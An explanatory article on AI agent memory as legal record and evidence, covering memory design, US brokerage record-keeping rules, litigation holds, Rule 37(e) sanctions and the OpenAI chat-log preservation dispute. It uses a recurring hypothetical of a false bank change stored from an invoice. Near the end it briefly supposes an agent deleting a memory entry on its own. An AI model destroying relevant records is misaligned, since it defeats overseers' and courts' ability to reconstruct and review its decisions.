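# AI agent memory as legal record, evidence and accountability tool

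## What does an AI agent remember, and where is it stored?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. The model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Agent memory is the information that the application around the model stores and can feed back to it later, such as a customer's preferences, the state of an unfinished order, or a note that one supplier tends to ship late. Developers build this memory to influence what the agent does next. It consists of files and database entries held by a company, and several bodies of law govern what companies do with them.

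Suppose a company in the EU uses an agent to handle its purchasing. The agent's memory holds a supplier's email that names an employee, Ms Rossi, along with a summary of that email. It also holds a false change of bank details that arrived in an invoice. If the agent acts on the change, it will pay the wrong account.

### Three things people call memory

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a post by Loomba and Leong (2026) for the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes three meanings of "memory": what a model learned in training, the text it can currently work from (its context), and what the application saves for later use. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes the same distinctions, calling them parametric, working and explicit external memory.

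The purchasing agent uses all three when it handles an invoice. Its general knowledge of what an invoice is comes from training. The context contains the invoice itself, the agent's instructions and anything else the application has added. If the email naming Ms Rossi came months ago, it reaches the model only because the application stored it and now puts it back into the context. Loomba and Leong stress that ordinary use almost never changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Even within one conversation, the application typically resends the history, or a summary of it, with every new message.

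Most of the legal questions concern what the application stores, because someone can find it. Loomba and Leong compare it to a conventional database of personal information, which carries the usual duties of access, correction, deletion and security. Model parameters are far more opaque. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, points out that nobody can delete a fact from a matrix of weights the way they can delete a row from a table.

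Remembered information can also end up in a model's weights, though. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has that setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business workspaces. Ding and colleagues also describe research systems that write an agent's experience into small add-on sets of weights. They found no system that lets anyone trace a behaviour to one of these updates and reverse it.

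Where an agent's memory is stored depends on the product. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a setup for developers using Claude models, in which Claude requests file operations and the customer's own software carries them out on storage the customer controls. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a collection of text documents that is stored on Anthropic's platform and appears as a folder in the agent's workspace. A customer can also acquire a memory store without noticing. *Stateful AI*, a post by Pillsbury lawyers on Internet & Technology Law, gives the hypothetical example of a business that contracts for processing only in the EU. Months later, its model provider turns on a memory feature that stores data in the United States. The prompts may still go to an EU data centre while the notes made from them go elsewhere. For the purchasing company, the summary of Ms Rossi's email would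 then be stored in a different country from the email itself.

### How an item enters, changes and leaves

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe the life of a memory item with three operations. Formation (F) picks out of new material whatever may be useful later. Evolution (E) fits it into the existing store by merging, correcting or dropping entries. Retrieval (R) selects what the model gets to see. If M(t) is the store at step t and φ(t) is the new material, then

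M(t+1) = E(F(M(t), φ(t)))

and the model receives R(M(t), o(t), Q), where o(t) is what the agent currently observes and Q is its task. The notation is abstract, but it matters to anyone who has to reconstruct a decision afterwards. The model usually acted on a selection from the store and not on the whole of it. Today's store is also the wrong one to look at. An investigator needs the store as it stood at that step, and the query that drew on it.

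Writing to memory is selective. With Anthropic's memory tool, an automatic instruction tells Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to note its progress as it works, because its context could be lost at any moment. *Memory types*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that the AgentCore service saves each exchange as an event, and that a background process then extracts the summaries, facts and preferences worth keeping. Checks on whether new information is true, or comes from someone entitled to supply it, are less common. Ding and colleagues found 200 works that dealt with writing and 87 that touched on validation, most of them only implicitly. A system without such a check would store the false bank details.

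Summarising may happen at once or much later. The default instructions for AWS's extraction model, reproduced in *How it works*, call for standalone facts in simple sentences, with names in place of pronouns. Each fact can then be used by itself, but a person's name also appears in more places. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature still in research preview, a model makes a later and more thorough pass. It reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new, reorganised store, merging duplicates and adding fresh insights. The old store stays unchanged until someone deletes it.

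*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a common retrieval design. Software turns each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too, finds the passages whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and puts those passages at the front of the context. Loomba and Leong note that models can fail to use material in the middle of a long input. A retrieval trace therefore proves that an item was available to the model, but not that it influenced the output.

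Stored items depart furthest from what anyone originally wrote when they are updated. The AWS instructions have the model add each new fact as a new entry, merge it into an existing one, or skip it. A merged entry keeps the timestamp of the original fact, so words from two different days can appear under one date. To limit this problem, the instructions call for a separate entry when the new fact describes an event with its own date or contradicts an existing entry. Anthropic's dreams instead resolve contradictions by replacing the older entry with the latest value. In the purchasing agent's case, the AWS rule would probably keep both the true and the false account numbers, while the latest-value rule could replace the true number with the false one in the new store because the false one came later.

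Discarding a memory can mean deleting it or only making it less likely to be used. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has opened for a long time. Ding and colleagues report that other systems rank little-used memories lower but keep their full text, so the right query can still retrieve them. ChatGPT has a "Don't mention this again" option that reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete its source. Researchers have studied discarding much less than retrieval. Of the 435 works, 269 dealt with retrieval, 88 with auditing how an agent used its state, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with rollback, which means reversing the effects of a bad entry.

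### One sentence, several copies

An item in the store can take any of the forms below.

| Form | What it contains | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Messages, tool results and documents in their original wording | The application copies them in |
| Summary | A shorter retelling of a session or document | A language model |
| Extracted fact | One standalone statement, such as a preference or an order number | A language model |
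| Embedding | Numbers that let software search by meaning | An embedding model |
| Instruction file | Standing directions for the agent | Usually a person |

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instruction files, which people write for the company's coding agent, from notes the agent writes for itself based on the corrections and preferences it encounters. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, cite earlier work that largely recovered the original text from embeddings, even though embeddings look anonymous.

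Ameur and colleagues distinguish source objects, which the agent received from outside, such as Ms Rossi's email, from derived objects, which it wrote from other objects, such as the summary. In their example, a user named Alice tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. The software embeds each of these for search, and the nightly backup copies all of them. These copies come from routine steps, without anyone deciding to keep the code in so many places. Retrieved memories also go back into the context the model writes from, so new memories can be derived from old ones.

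When Ameur and colleagues ran a memory system over a set of long test conversations, the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. They had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, and a small model copied 14 of them word for word into derived memories and recorded the topic of 22. Commercial products can also store the same detail more than once. A developer on AWS can switch on several extraction strategies at once, so that one message yields a fact, a preference and a line in a summary. OpenAI says the same detail may be in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it.

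A derived copy can also be wrong when its source is right. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that concludes the user no longer has the allergy. Privacy law can apply to such conclusions. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate, and California's privacy statute counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. Checking an inference requires the original, which may no longer exist. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) describes a change that lets developers send content for extraction without storing the raw event.

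### Memory and the event log

Unlike the material described so far, which software rewrites to keep it useful, an event log is a time-ordered list of what the agent wrote, read, changed and did. It is separate from the memory the agent works from and should not be rewritten afterwards. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), which describes such a log for coding agents, contrasts using semantic memory to find which passage seems relevant with using a log to find out which event occurred and who produced it.

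Products increasingly contain both. AWS stores immutable, timestamped raw events and builds long-term records from them. In Anthropic's hosted store, the agent can edit a memory, and the platform saves an unalterable version at each change. Those versions remain after the memory is deleted, but only for a limited time. A customer can redact the content of an old version while keeping the record of who changed what and when. The session's event stream includes both the agent's reads and its writes.

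A few developers go further and make the log the primary record. In *PROJECTMEM* (2026), also for coding agents, the application only ever adds to the log. After each addition, it uses a fixed procedure, with no model involved, to regenerate the summary that the agent reads. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues for a similar design because ordinary memory systems preserve provenance only in part. Provenance is a note of where an item came from, when, and which earlier items it was made from. Ameur and colleagues point out that the memory software has to record this when it writes the item. Without provenance, an investigator who finds Ms Rossi named in the summary may be unable to show which email that came from.

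A log can still mislead. The one in *PROJECTMEM* is a text file that a person can edit by hand, and agents write most of its entries, so its contents depend partly on the instructions those agents received. Even a log that records every event accurately can contain false information. For example, it could correctly show that an invoice with new bank details arrived on a certain day, even though those details were false. Ding and colleagues add that a log from which nobody can remove anything is legally hard to reconcile with a request to delete data.

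### What the law requires of the store

A record is information that a company keeps as proof of its business, often because a law requires it to do so for a set period. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other and from third parties. Digital material subject to discovery is called electronically stored information, or ESI. A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter to a current or expected lawsuit or investigation. A party commits spoliation if it loses or destroys evidence it had a duty to preserve. Erasure is the deletion of personal data at the request of the person it concerns, chiefly under Article 17 of the GDPR. In an audit, someone independent of the work examines what a company did and on what basis. A company may therefore have to keep an item in the store as a record, produce it in discovery,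 preserve it under a legal hold, delete it after an erasure request, or explain it in an audit.

More than one of these can apply to the same item. The supplier's email may be a record of a purchase, and it may become evidence if the two companies have a dispute. In either case it contains Ms Rossi's personal data. The summary repeats her name but may be kept on a different schedule. Internet & Technology Law warns that a company can delete its raw logs on time and still hold what the system derived from them. The company has good reason to remove the false bank details from live memory, the part of the store that the agent can still read and act on. But those details are also evidence of how someone tried to divert a payment, so the company may need to preserve a copy that is accessible to its lawyers and auditors but not to the agent.

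## When must an agent's memory be kept as a record?

Record-keeping laws generally define a record by its content and how an organisation uses it, regardless of file type. Tax and company law oblige the purchasing company to keep its invoices and contracts, wherever it stores them, for periods that vary by country. The notes an agent writes for later use are harder to classify because the drafters of these laws did not have them in mind. US securities law is a good test because it lists item by item what a firm must keep.

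### What a US brokerage must keep

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, lists dozens of categories of records. An agent's memory could hold material from several of them.

| Hypothetical memory item | Category in the rule | Minimum period |
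|---|---|---|
| A client's message asking the firm to sell shares | Communications relating to the firm's "business as such", including internal memoranda | 3 years |
| The written terms a client accepted | Written agreements, including those about an account | 3 years |
| Notes made while calculating the firm's capital | Working papers for capital computations | 3 years |
| A customer's income or investment objectives | Account record information | 6 years after the account closes or the information is collected, provided, replaced or updated, whichever is earlier |
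| Standing directions for reviewing employees' trades | Compliance and supervisory manuals, with their revisions | 3 years after the firm stops using the manual |

For the first three categories, the firm must also keep the material easily accessible for the first two years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokerages under the SEC, sets a default period of six years in *4511. General Requirements*. That default covers only records that FINRA's own rules require and for which no other period exists, so the period for communications remains three years.

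The rule expressly covers working papers for capital computations and internal audits, so calling something a working file does not exempt it. Several of the listed categories also cover information that was never sent to anyone. If a brokerage keeps its customers' investment objectives only in an agent's memory, it must preserve those entries even if no employee ever opens them.

### Is a memory item a communication?

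Most of the legal debate so far is about the narrower question of whether an employee's prompts to a chatbot, and its answers, are communications that a brokerage must keep. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided this, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026).

*AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, gives arguments for and against treating AI chats as records that firms must keep. One argument against is that typing a prompt resembles entering a search query or running a spreadsheet calculation, which firms do not generally keep as communications. Another is that a chat about drafting a compliance policy may fall outside the firm's "business as such". The arguments in favor are that the exchange reads like a conversation, that the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may review it, and that FINRA already holds firms responsible for what their chatbots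 tell the public. Diamond and Sheridan also argue that keeping chats serves the purpose of the rule, because a chat can show how a firm reached a decision and how carefully it checked, as internal memoranda and compliance work papers do. If firms could discard such chats, staff could hide their shortcuts from examiners.

In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, decided by a federal court in Illinois in February 2026, a brokerage argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that some text messages did not relate to its securities business. Diamond and Sheridan report that it lost on both points. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase. SIFMA, the industry's trade association, goes further in *Communications Retention Rules*, which proposes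 limiting retention to client-facing communications that deal substantively with investment advice or transactions. Under that proposal, firms would not have to keep most of an agent's internal notes as communications.

These arguments apply only in part to stored memory. It is less like a search query, because people don't save queries to guide decisions months later. But a communication needs a recipient, and a note read only by the agent that wrote it is closer to an entry in a private notebook. The note starts to resemble an internal memorandum when employees, or agents working for other employees, read it. A brokerage that shares one memory store across a team therefore has a weaker case for leaving its contents out of the archive.

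FINRA has not required firms to keep agent memory. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2025) reports that FINRA asked firms about the difficulties of keeping records of AI chatbots and AI-generated meeting summaries. Of the items in FINRA's published questions, these summaries are the most similar to the notes an agent derives from a conversation. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says firms "may want to consider" storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. Its suggestions for agents include working out how to track their actions and decisions. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post on agents by FINRA executive Ruppert, carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

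FINRA's latest report, for 2027, continues in this direction. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that it warns of the "limited auditability" of agents and suggests detailed activity logs. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. An activity log records events, so a firm that keeps one still has to decide whether the memory entries themselves are records. Saurack, a lawyer, finds that many firms are moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and advises them to do so by default when customer information is involved. This advice is cautious and may go beyond what the rule requires.

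### Two ways to store a record

A brokerage that keeps its required records electronically can choose between two methods. One is to store them exclusively in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, often called WORM ("write once, read many"), so any correction has to be a new entry alongside the original.

The other method is to let records change but keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The SEC's 2022 amendments added this option (Federal Register, 2022). The trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action and, where applicable, who was responsible. It must also include anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original. Whichever method a firm uses, it must keep it in place for the whole retention period.

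The audit trail suits agent memory better because memory software constantly rewrites entries. A firm could let its agent correct or delete an item in live memory as long as the earlier wording remained recoverable. Ordinary memory products do not automatically produce such a trail. For example, the rule requires the time of each change, but a merged AWS entry has only the original fact's timestamp, so a firm would have to get the time of the merge from a separate log. Anthropic's hosted store comes closer because it saves versions, but a brokerage relying on them would need to copy them into its own archive before they expired.

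The rule's wording also fits software awkwardly, because when an agent rewrites an entry overnight, there may be no individual to identify. The firm would be wise to log which agent made the change, which model version it ran on and which source item prompted it, because an examiner will need those details to judge whether the record is reliable. The firm must also be able to hand over records in a human-readable format, which an embedding alone would not satisfy.

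If a brokerage keeps required records on another company's servers, that company generally has to file a written undertaking with the SEC, acknowledging that the records belong to the brokerage and promising to cooperate with examinations. The brokerage remains responsible regardless of its contract with the host. FINRA's 2026 report describes firms that had not properly checked whether their vendors could meet record-keeping requirements. A firm could easily repeat that mistake with agent memory by letting some customer information exist only on a model provider's platform.

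### When "30 days" becomes "60 days"

Suppose a brokerage's agent overwrites its note that a corporate client "pays in 30 days" with "pays in 60 days". Whether it has altered a record depends on where the original note came from.

If the client signed an amendment to its contract and the firm archived it with the original agreement, the agent's note is a convenience copy. The records are the amendment and the original agreement, which the agent has not changed.

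But perhaps the client agreed to the new terms in a chat with the agent, and the firm kept only the extracted fact. This could happen by design if the firm used AWS's option to skip storing the raw event. The firm would then have broken the rule before the agent overwrote anything, because it had to keep the originals of communications it received and copies of those it sent, and a model's four-word paraphrase is neither. The chat in which the client first agreed to 30 days may be missing too. If so, the overwritten note was the last trace of the old terms, and a firm without an audit trail can no longer show what they were.

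The note might also be an inference. The agent could have concluded from past payments that the client usually pays within 30 days, then revised that estimate as payments slowed. No agreement changed, and the rule has no general category for an agent's guesses. But it does cover some estimates that a firm relied on, such as the written determination of default risk that a brokerage must keep for certain securities offerings. If the agent's estimate was used in such a determination, the earlier figure would matter even after the agent revised it.

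Customer account information is the clearest case. Suppose the agent changes a customer's investment objective from "growth" to "income". The retention period for this category expressly refers to information that a firm has replaced or updated. On a natural reading, the firm must keep the old objective for six years after the change, unless the account closed earlier. An examiner reviewing a risky purchase made in May would need to know the customer's objective at that time.

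The same is true of the payment note. If the agent sent the client a reminder on day 31, the reminder was correct under the old terms, but someone who saw only the new terms in the current memory would mistake it for an error.

### Working file or record?

Under the US Federal Records Act, recorded information in any form is a record if a federal agency made or received it in the course of public business and kept it, or should keep it, as evidence of the agency's decisions and activities or for the value of the information. An AI system's notes can meet that definition as readily as a typed memo.

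Regulations from the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, treat working files such as drafts and rough notes as records if their creator made them available to other employees for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain what the agency decided or did. An AI agent's memory would probably meet this test if other staff could use it and it contained the only explanation of why the agent rejected an application. A private store of reminders that merely repeat archived emails would probably not qualify.

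Even then, an agency does not have to keep every item for years. The Archives' general schedule has a category for transitory records, which an agency needs only for a short time, generally less than 180 days, and can destroy once it no longer needs them. Transitory records are still records, so an agency needs the schedule's authority to delete them. The category excludes anything required as evidence of decision-making. It clearly covers an agent's note that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, but not a note that an applicant's income is too low for a benefit, if the agent or an official used that note to decide the case.

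An organisation has a reasonable case for treating most agent memory as a transitory working file. Much of it repeats documents the organisation already keeps. No person has approved the wording, and the agent may revise it several times a day. Keeping every version would also preserve mistakes and personal data the organisation has no other reason to hold.

The case for keeping an agent's memory as a record is that the agent may act on it without checking the source. An employee who writes a rough note about a contract will often reread the contract before acting. An agent may act on the note alone, because the note is what the software gave the model. If the two differ, keeping only the contract shows what the agent should have known but doesn't explain its action, because the note contains the information it had.

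The second argument is stronger for notes that the agent used in a decision affecting money, customers or someone's rights, and the first is stronger for nearly everything else. But a company often cannot tell which kind of note it has when the agent writes it. A reminder about payment terms, for example, looks trivial until someone disputes an invoice. A company with strict record-keeping duties should therefore have the agent's software log each change as it happens, then apply different retention periods to different kinds of entry. Deleting everything on a short cycle is risky, and an expected lawsuit can require the company to suspend even a proper deletion schedule.

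Whether the purchasing company needs to keep the memory entry containing the false bank details depends largely on whether the agent used it. If the agent paid the wrong account, the company needs the entry as it stood that day, along with the invoice it came from, to explain the payment to its accountants. If an employee caught the change before the agent retrieved it, the archived invoice already contains the same false number, and the company has much less reason to keep the agent's copy as a business record.

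## What must be preserved once a lawsuit is expected?

In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve anything likely to matter as evidence, including material it was previously free to delete. Agent memory complicates this duty because the software keeps merging and discarding entries unless someone changes its settings.

### When the duty begins

The duty to preserve evidence often starts before anyone files a complaint. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, rely on a test from *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, a 2001 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. It requires a party to preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. A letter from a customer's lawyer will often be enough to trigger the duty, though a routine query about a late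 invoice usually won't.

Once a lawsuit is expected, the company must suspend routine deletion of relevant material and issue a legal hold, as a federal court in New York explained in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003). The publishers also cite a 2015 ruling that a party must take active steps to prevent accidental loss. A notice asking employees not to delete emails is therefore not enough if nobody tells the agent's administrator about the hold.

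Suppose the supplier is American and can sue the purchasing company in a US federal court. On 3 March the agent pays an invoice into the wrong account. On 2 April the company discovers the false bank details, and the supplier's lawyer threatens to sue. The company's duty to preserve evidence begins on 2 April at the latest, even if the supplier doesn't file its complaint until July.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

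Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs sanctions for losing electronically stored information. A court has to answer four questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it through further discovery?
4. Did the loss prejudice the other side, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

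If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rule provides no sanction. The drafting committee's note to the current version, adopted in 2015, says that reasonable steps need not be perfect. Courts can consider a party's resources and the routine, good-faith operation of its computer systems. But the note adds that a party may have to intervene in that operation once it expects litigation. On the third question, a deleted email is replaceable if the recipient still has it.

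If the loss prejudiced the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might let the jury hear about the loss or bar the party that lost the data from using certain evidence. In *Medcenter Holdings v. WebMD* (2024), which the publishers cite, the court barred a party from offering any evidence that relied on or derived from data it had lost. By analogy, a company that lost its transcripts might be unable to use the agent's summaries of them. According to another decision the publishers cite, the surviving evidence need only plausibly suggest that the lost material could have helped the other side, which need not prove that the material would have won its case.

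The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Even serious carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that the other side must show that this intent was more likely than not. Under the committee's note, judges should not use the milder measures to achieve the same effect without a finding of intent.

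A party that disobeys a specific court order faces a different rule, Rule 37(b), which allows a court to treat disputed facts as established. The publishers cite decisions that imposed sanctions under this rule for negligence alone. An explicit preservation order therefore makes later deletions much riskier.

### The OpenAI log dispute

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers later brought related cases. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers. Much of the evidence for this is in ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what the system answered. The Times wrote to OpenAI about preserving the logs in January 2024. A year later, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve them.

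Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". At a conference in January 2025, she asked whether OpenAI could segregate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May she still had no satisfactory answer, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that the volume of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. It applied even when a user had requested deletion or privacy laws might require it, so it potentially conflicted with European erasure law.

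OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing useful. This assumed that deleted chats were much like retained ones. Her second *Order* (2025), issued on 16 May, quoted a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January. A user gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If enough users did that, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying. She left relevance and proportionality open for further argument, and invited proposals for narrowing the order or testing whether the two groups of chats differed.

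District Judge Sidney Stein declined to undo the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference was weak evidence of how many users had done so, since people delete chats for many reasons. The better argument for the order was that OpenAI could delete preserved chats later but could not recover deleted ones.

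According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with content from developers using its programming interface (API). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI did not store. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. OpenAI could therefore remove a deleted chat from a user's account while keeping a copy for the court.

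The publishers and OpenAI then agreed to end the continuing duty as of 26 September 2025, in what became the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must keep the logs it had already segregated, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers identified, wherever the requests came from. The agreement expressly leaves Rule 37(e) duties unchanged.

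#### Twenty million chats, then 88 million more

The publishers and OpenAI separately disputed what OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million but later resisted producing the whole sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers' work.

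Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She reasoned that OpenAI had not explained why two safeguards were inadequate: removing identifying details from every chat, and the court's existing protective order, which restricts the use of confidential material. She also pointed to *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which a California court had ordered a party to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI had cited an earlier ruling in that case to support its sampling method, but did not explain why the later ruling should not also guide the court.

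In a December objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale violated Rule 26, which requires discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. The News Plaintiffs report that he considered the users' privacy interests weaker than those in a wiretapping case OpenAI relied on, because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. He also wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. The sample was at most about one in a thousand of the tens of billions of retained chats, but it still contained a great many strangers' conversations, so the argument for proportionality depended heavily on the privacy safeguards.

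OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January.

The court ordered a much larger production in March 2026. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". The publishers say that 78 million of them were in a dataset OpenAI had assembled by June 2023. They also say that in May 2026 OpenAI said this dataset had been available for inspection since April 2025, among its training data.

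#### The motion for sanctions

Lidgett (2026) reported in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* that the two sides were already arguing over missing logs in January 2026. Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March. On 9 July, the publishers filed a motion alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs since the first complaint, and that it kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They also say that when OpenAI prepared the sample of 20 million chats, it had to replace over a million selected chats because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

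The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, tell the jury about these findings, and award them legal fees.

OpenAI denies the allegations. A spokesperson called them "blatantly false" in an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne as *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal response, OpenAI calls the motion an "end run around proving their case" and says it spent millions of dollars on an unprecedented production, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the disputed conduct as routine discovery practice.

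The motion was still pending when OpenAI responded in mid-August, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled on it since. In September, OpenAI asked for a ruling without a trial in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The publishers' case is strongest for deletions after 13 May 2025, because OpenAI was then under an explicit order. For earlier deletions, OpenAI can point out that Wang had refused to require wholesale preservation. The publishers answer that they had asked OpenAI only to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. OpenAI said it had no tool to do so. The publishers now argue that it did have one, citing an OpenAI witness's testimony about internal tests for reproduced text. If the court agrees, this would support a finding of intent under Rule 37(e).

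Their complaint about compression is weaker, because data that a company can still decompress is probably not lost under Rule 37(e), even if it is expensive to search. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. But OpenAI's witness had described retrieving and decompressing stored chats to build the sample.

### Saved memories and other derived copies

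The preservation and production orders concern chat logs. The May 2025 order does not mention saved memories, memory summaries or embeddings, and neither does the agreement that ended it. If a user deleted both a chat and a saved memory that came from it in June 2025, the order clearly required OpenAI to keep the chat log, but it is arguable whether OpenAI also had to keep the saved memory.

The publishers had less reason to press for memories because their claims about ChatGPT's answers depend mainly on what it told users. But in a lawsuit over an agent's decision, a memory item may be the best evidence of the information the agent was using. If the item is relevant, the general duty to preserve covers it even if no court order mentions it.

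### A memory that summarises and discards by itself

Rule 37(e) does not exempt a deletion just because software carried it out, so a company facing a lawsuit has to find out which of its agent's automatic memory processes destroy relevant information.

| Automatic process | What may disappear | Sensible response under a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Merging or replacing entries | The earlier wording and its date | Pause it, or save each version first |
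| Deleting entries that the agent rarely uses | The whole entry | Pause it for relevant entries |
| Expiry of raw events and old versions | The source of a summary, or the history of an entry | Extend the period, or copy them before they expire |
| Writing a reorganised store beside the old one | Nothing, until someone deletes the old store | Keep the old store |
| Ranking little-used entries lower | No text, but the agent may stop retrieving the entry | Let it run, and keep the retrieval log |
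| Rebuilding the search index | Evidence of why the software selected one entry over another | Keep the old index if that selection is in dispute |

The company may not have to freeze the agent. It can save the false bank details separately before correcting the live memory, just as OpenAI removed deleted chats from users' accounts but kept them in a separate system.

Suppose the purchasing company doesn't do this. On 10 April, eight days after the lawyer's threat, an overnight process replaces the false account number with the correct one without saving the old entry. The company should have preserved that entry, because the lawsuit will be about why the agent paid the wrong account.

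Whether the company can replace the entry depends on what the supplier needs to prove. The archived invoice shows the false number, but not whether the agent recorded the change as a confirmed fact or as a request that someone still had to check. The supplier could use that detail to argue that the company was careless. Running the invoice through the model again might produce different wording, so it would be poor evidence of the original entry. A retrieval log with the entry's full text would be an adequate replacement.

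A court would then consider whether the company took reasonable steps. If an administrator could have paused the process with one setting, a large company will struggle to explain why nobody did. A small business whose vendor never disclosed the process has a better excuse. A lossy summary is also harder to defend than OpenAI's compression, because nobody can recover the original words from the summary.

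If the company overlooked the overnight process, that looks like negligence. A court could still remedy the harm to the other side's case, for example by barring the company from claiming that the lost entry had marked the bank details as unverified. The company faces greater risk if its lawyer had warned about the process and a manager deliberately left it running. The publishers cite decisions in which courts inferred intent because the party had no credible innocent explanation, and one that allowed the inference even though the party had offered a credible one.

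An agent might also delete an entry on its own. Rule 37(e) concerns the intent of a party to the lawsuit, so a court would probably look at what the company's staff knew and how they had instructed the agent. A standing instruction to remove anything that could embarrass the company would be damaging evidence.

### Is a snapshot enough?

As soon as the company expects a lawsuit, it should take a snapshot, which is a copy of the entire store at one moment. This quickly protects everything still in it. A single snapshot is enough only if it contains the relevant information as it stood when the agent acted and nothing relevant will change afterwards.

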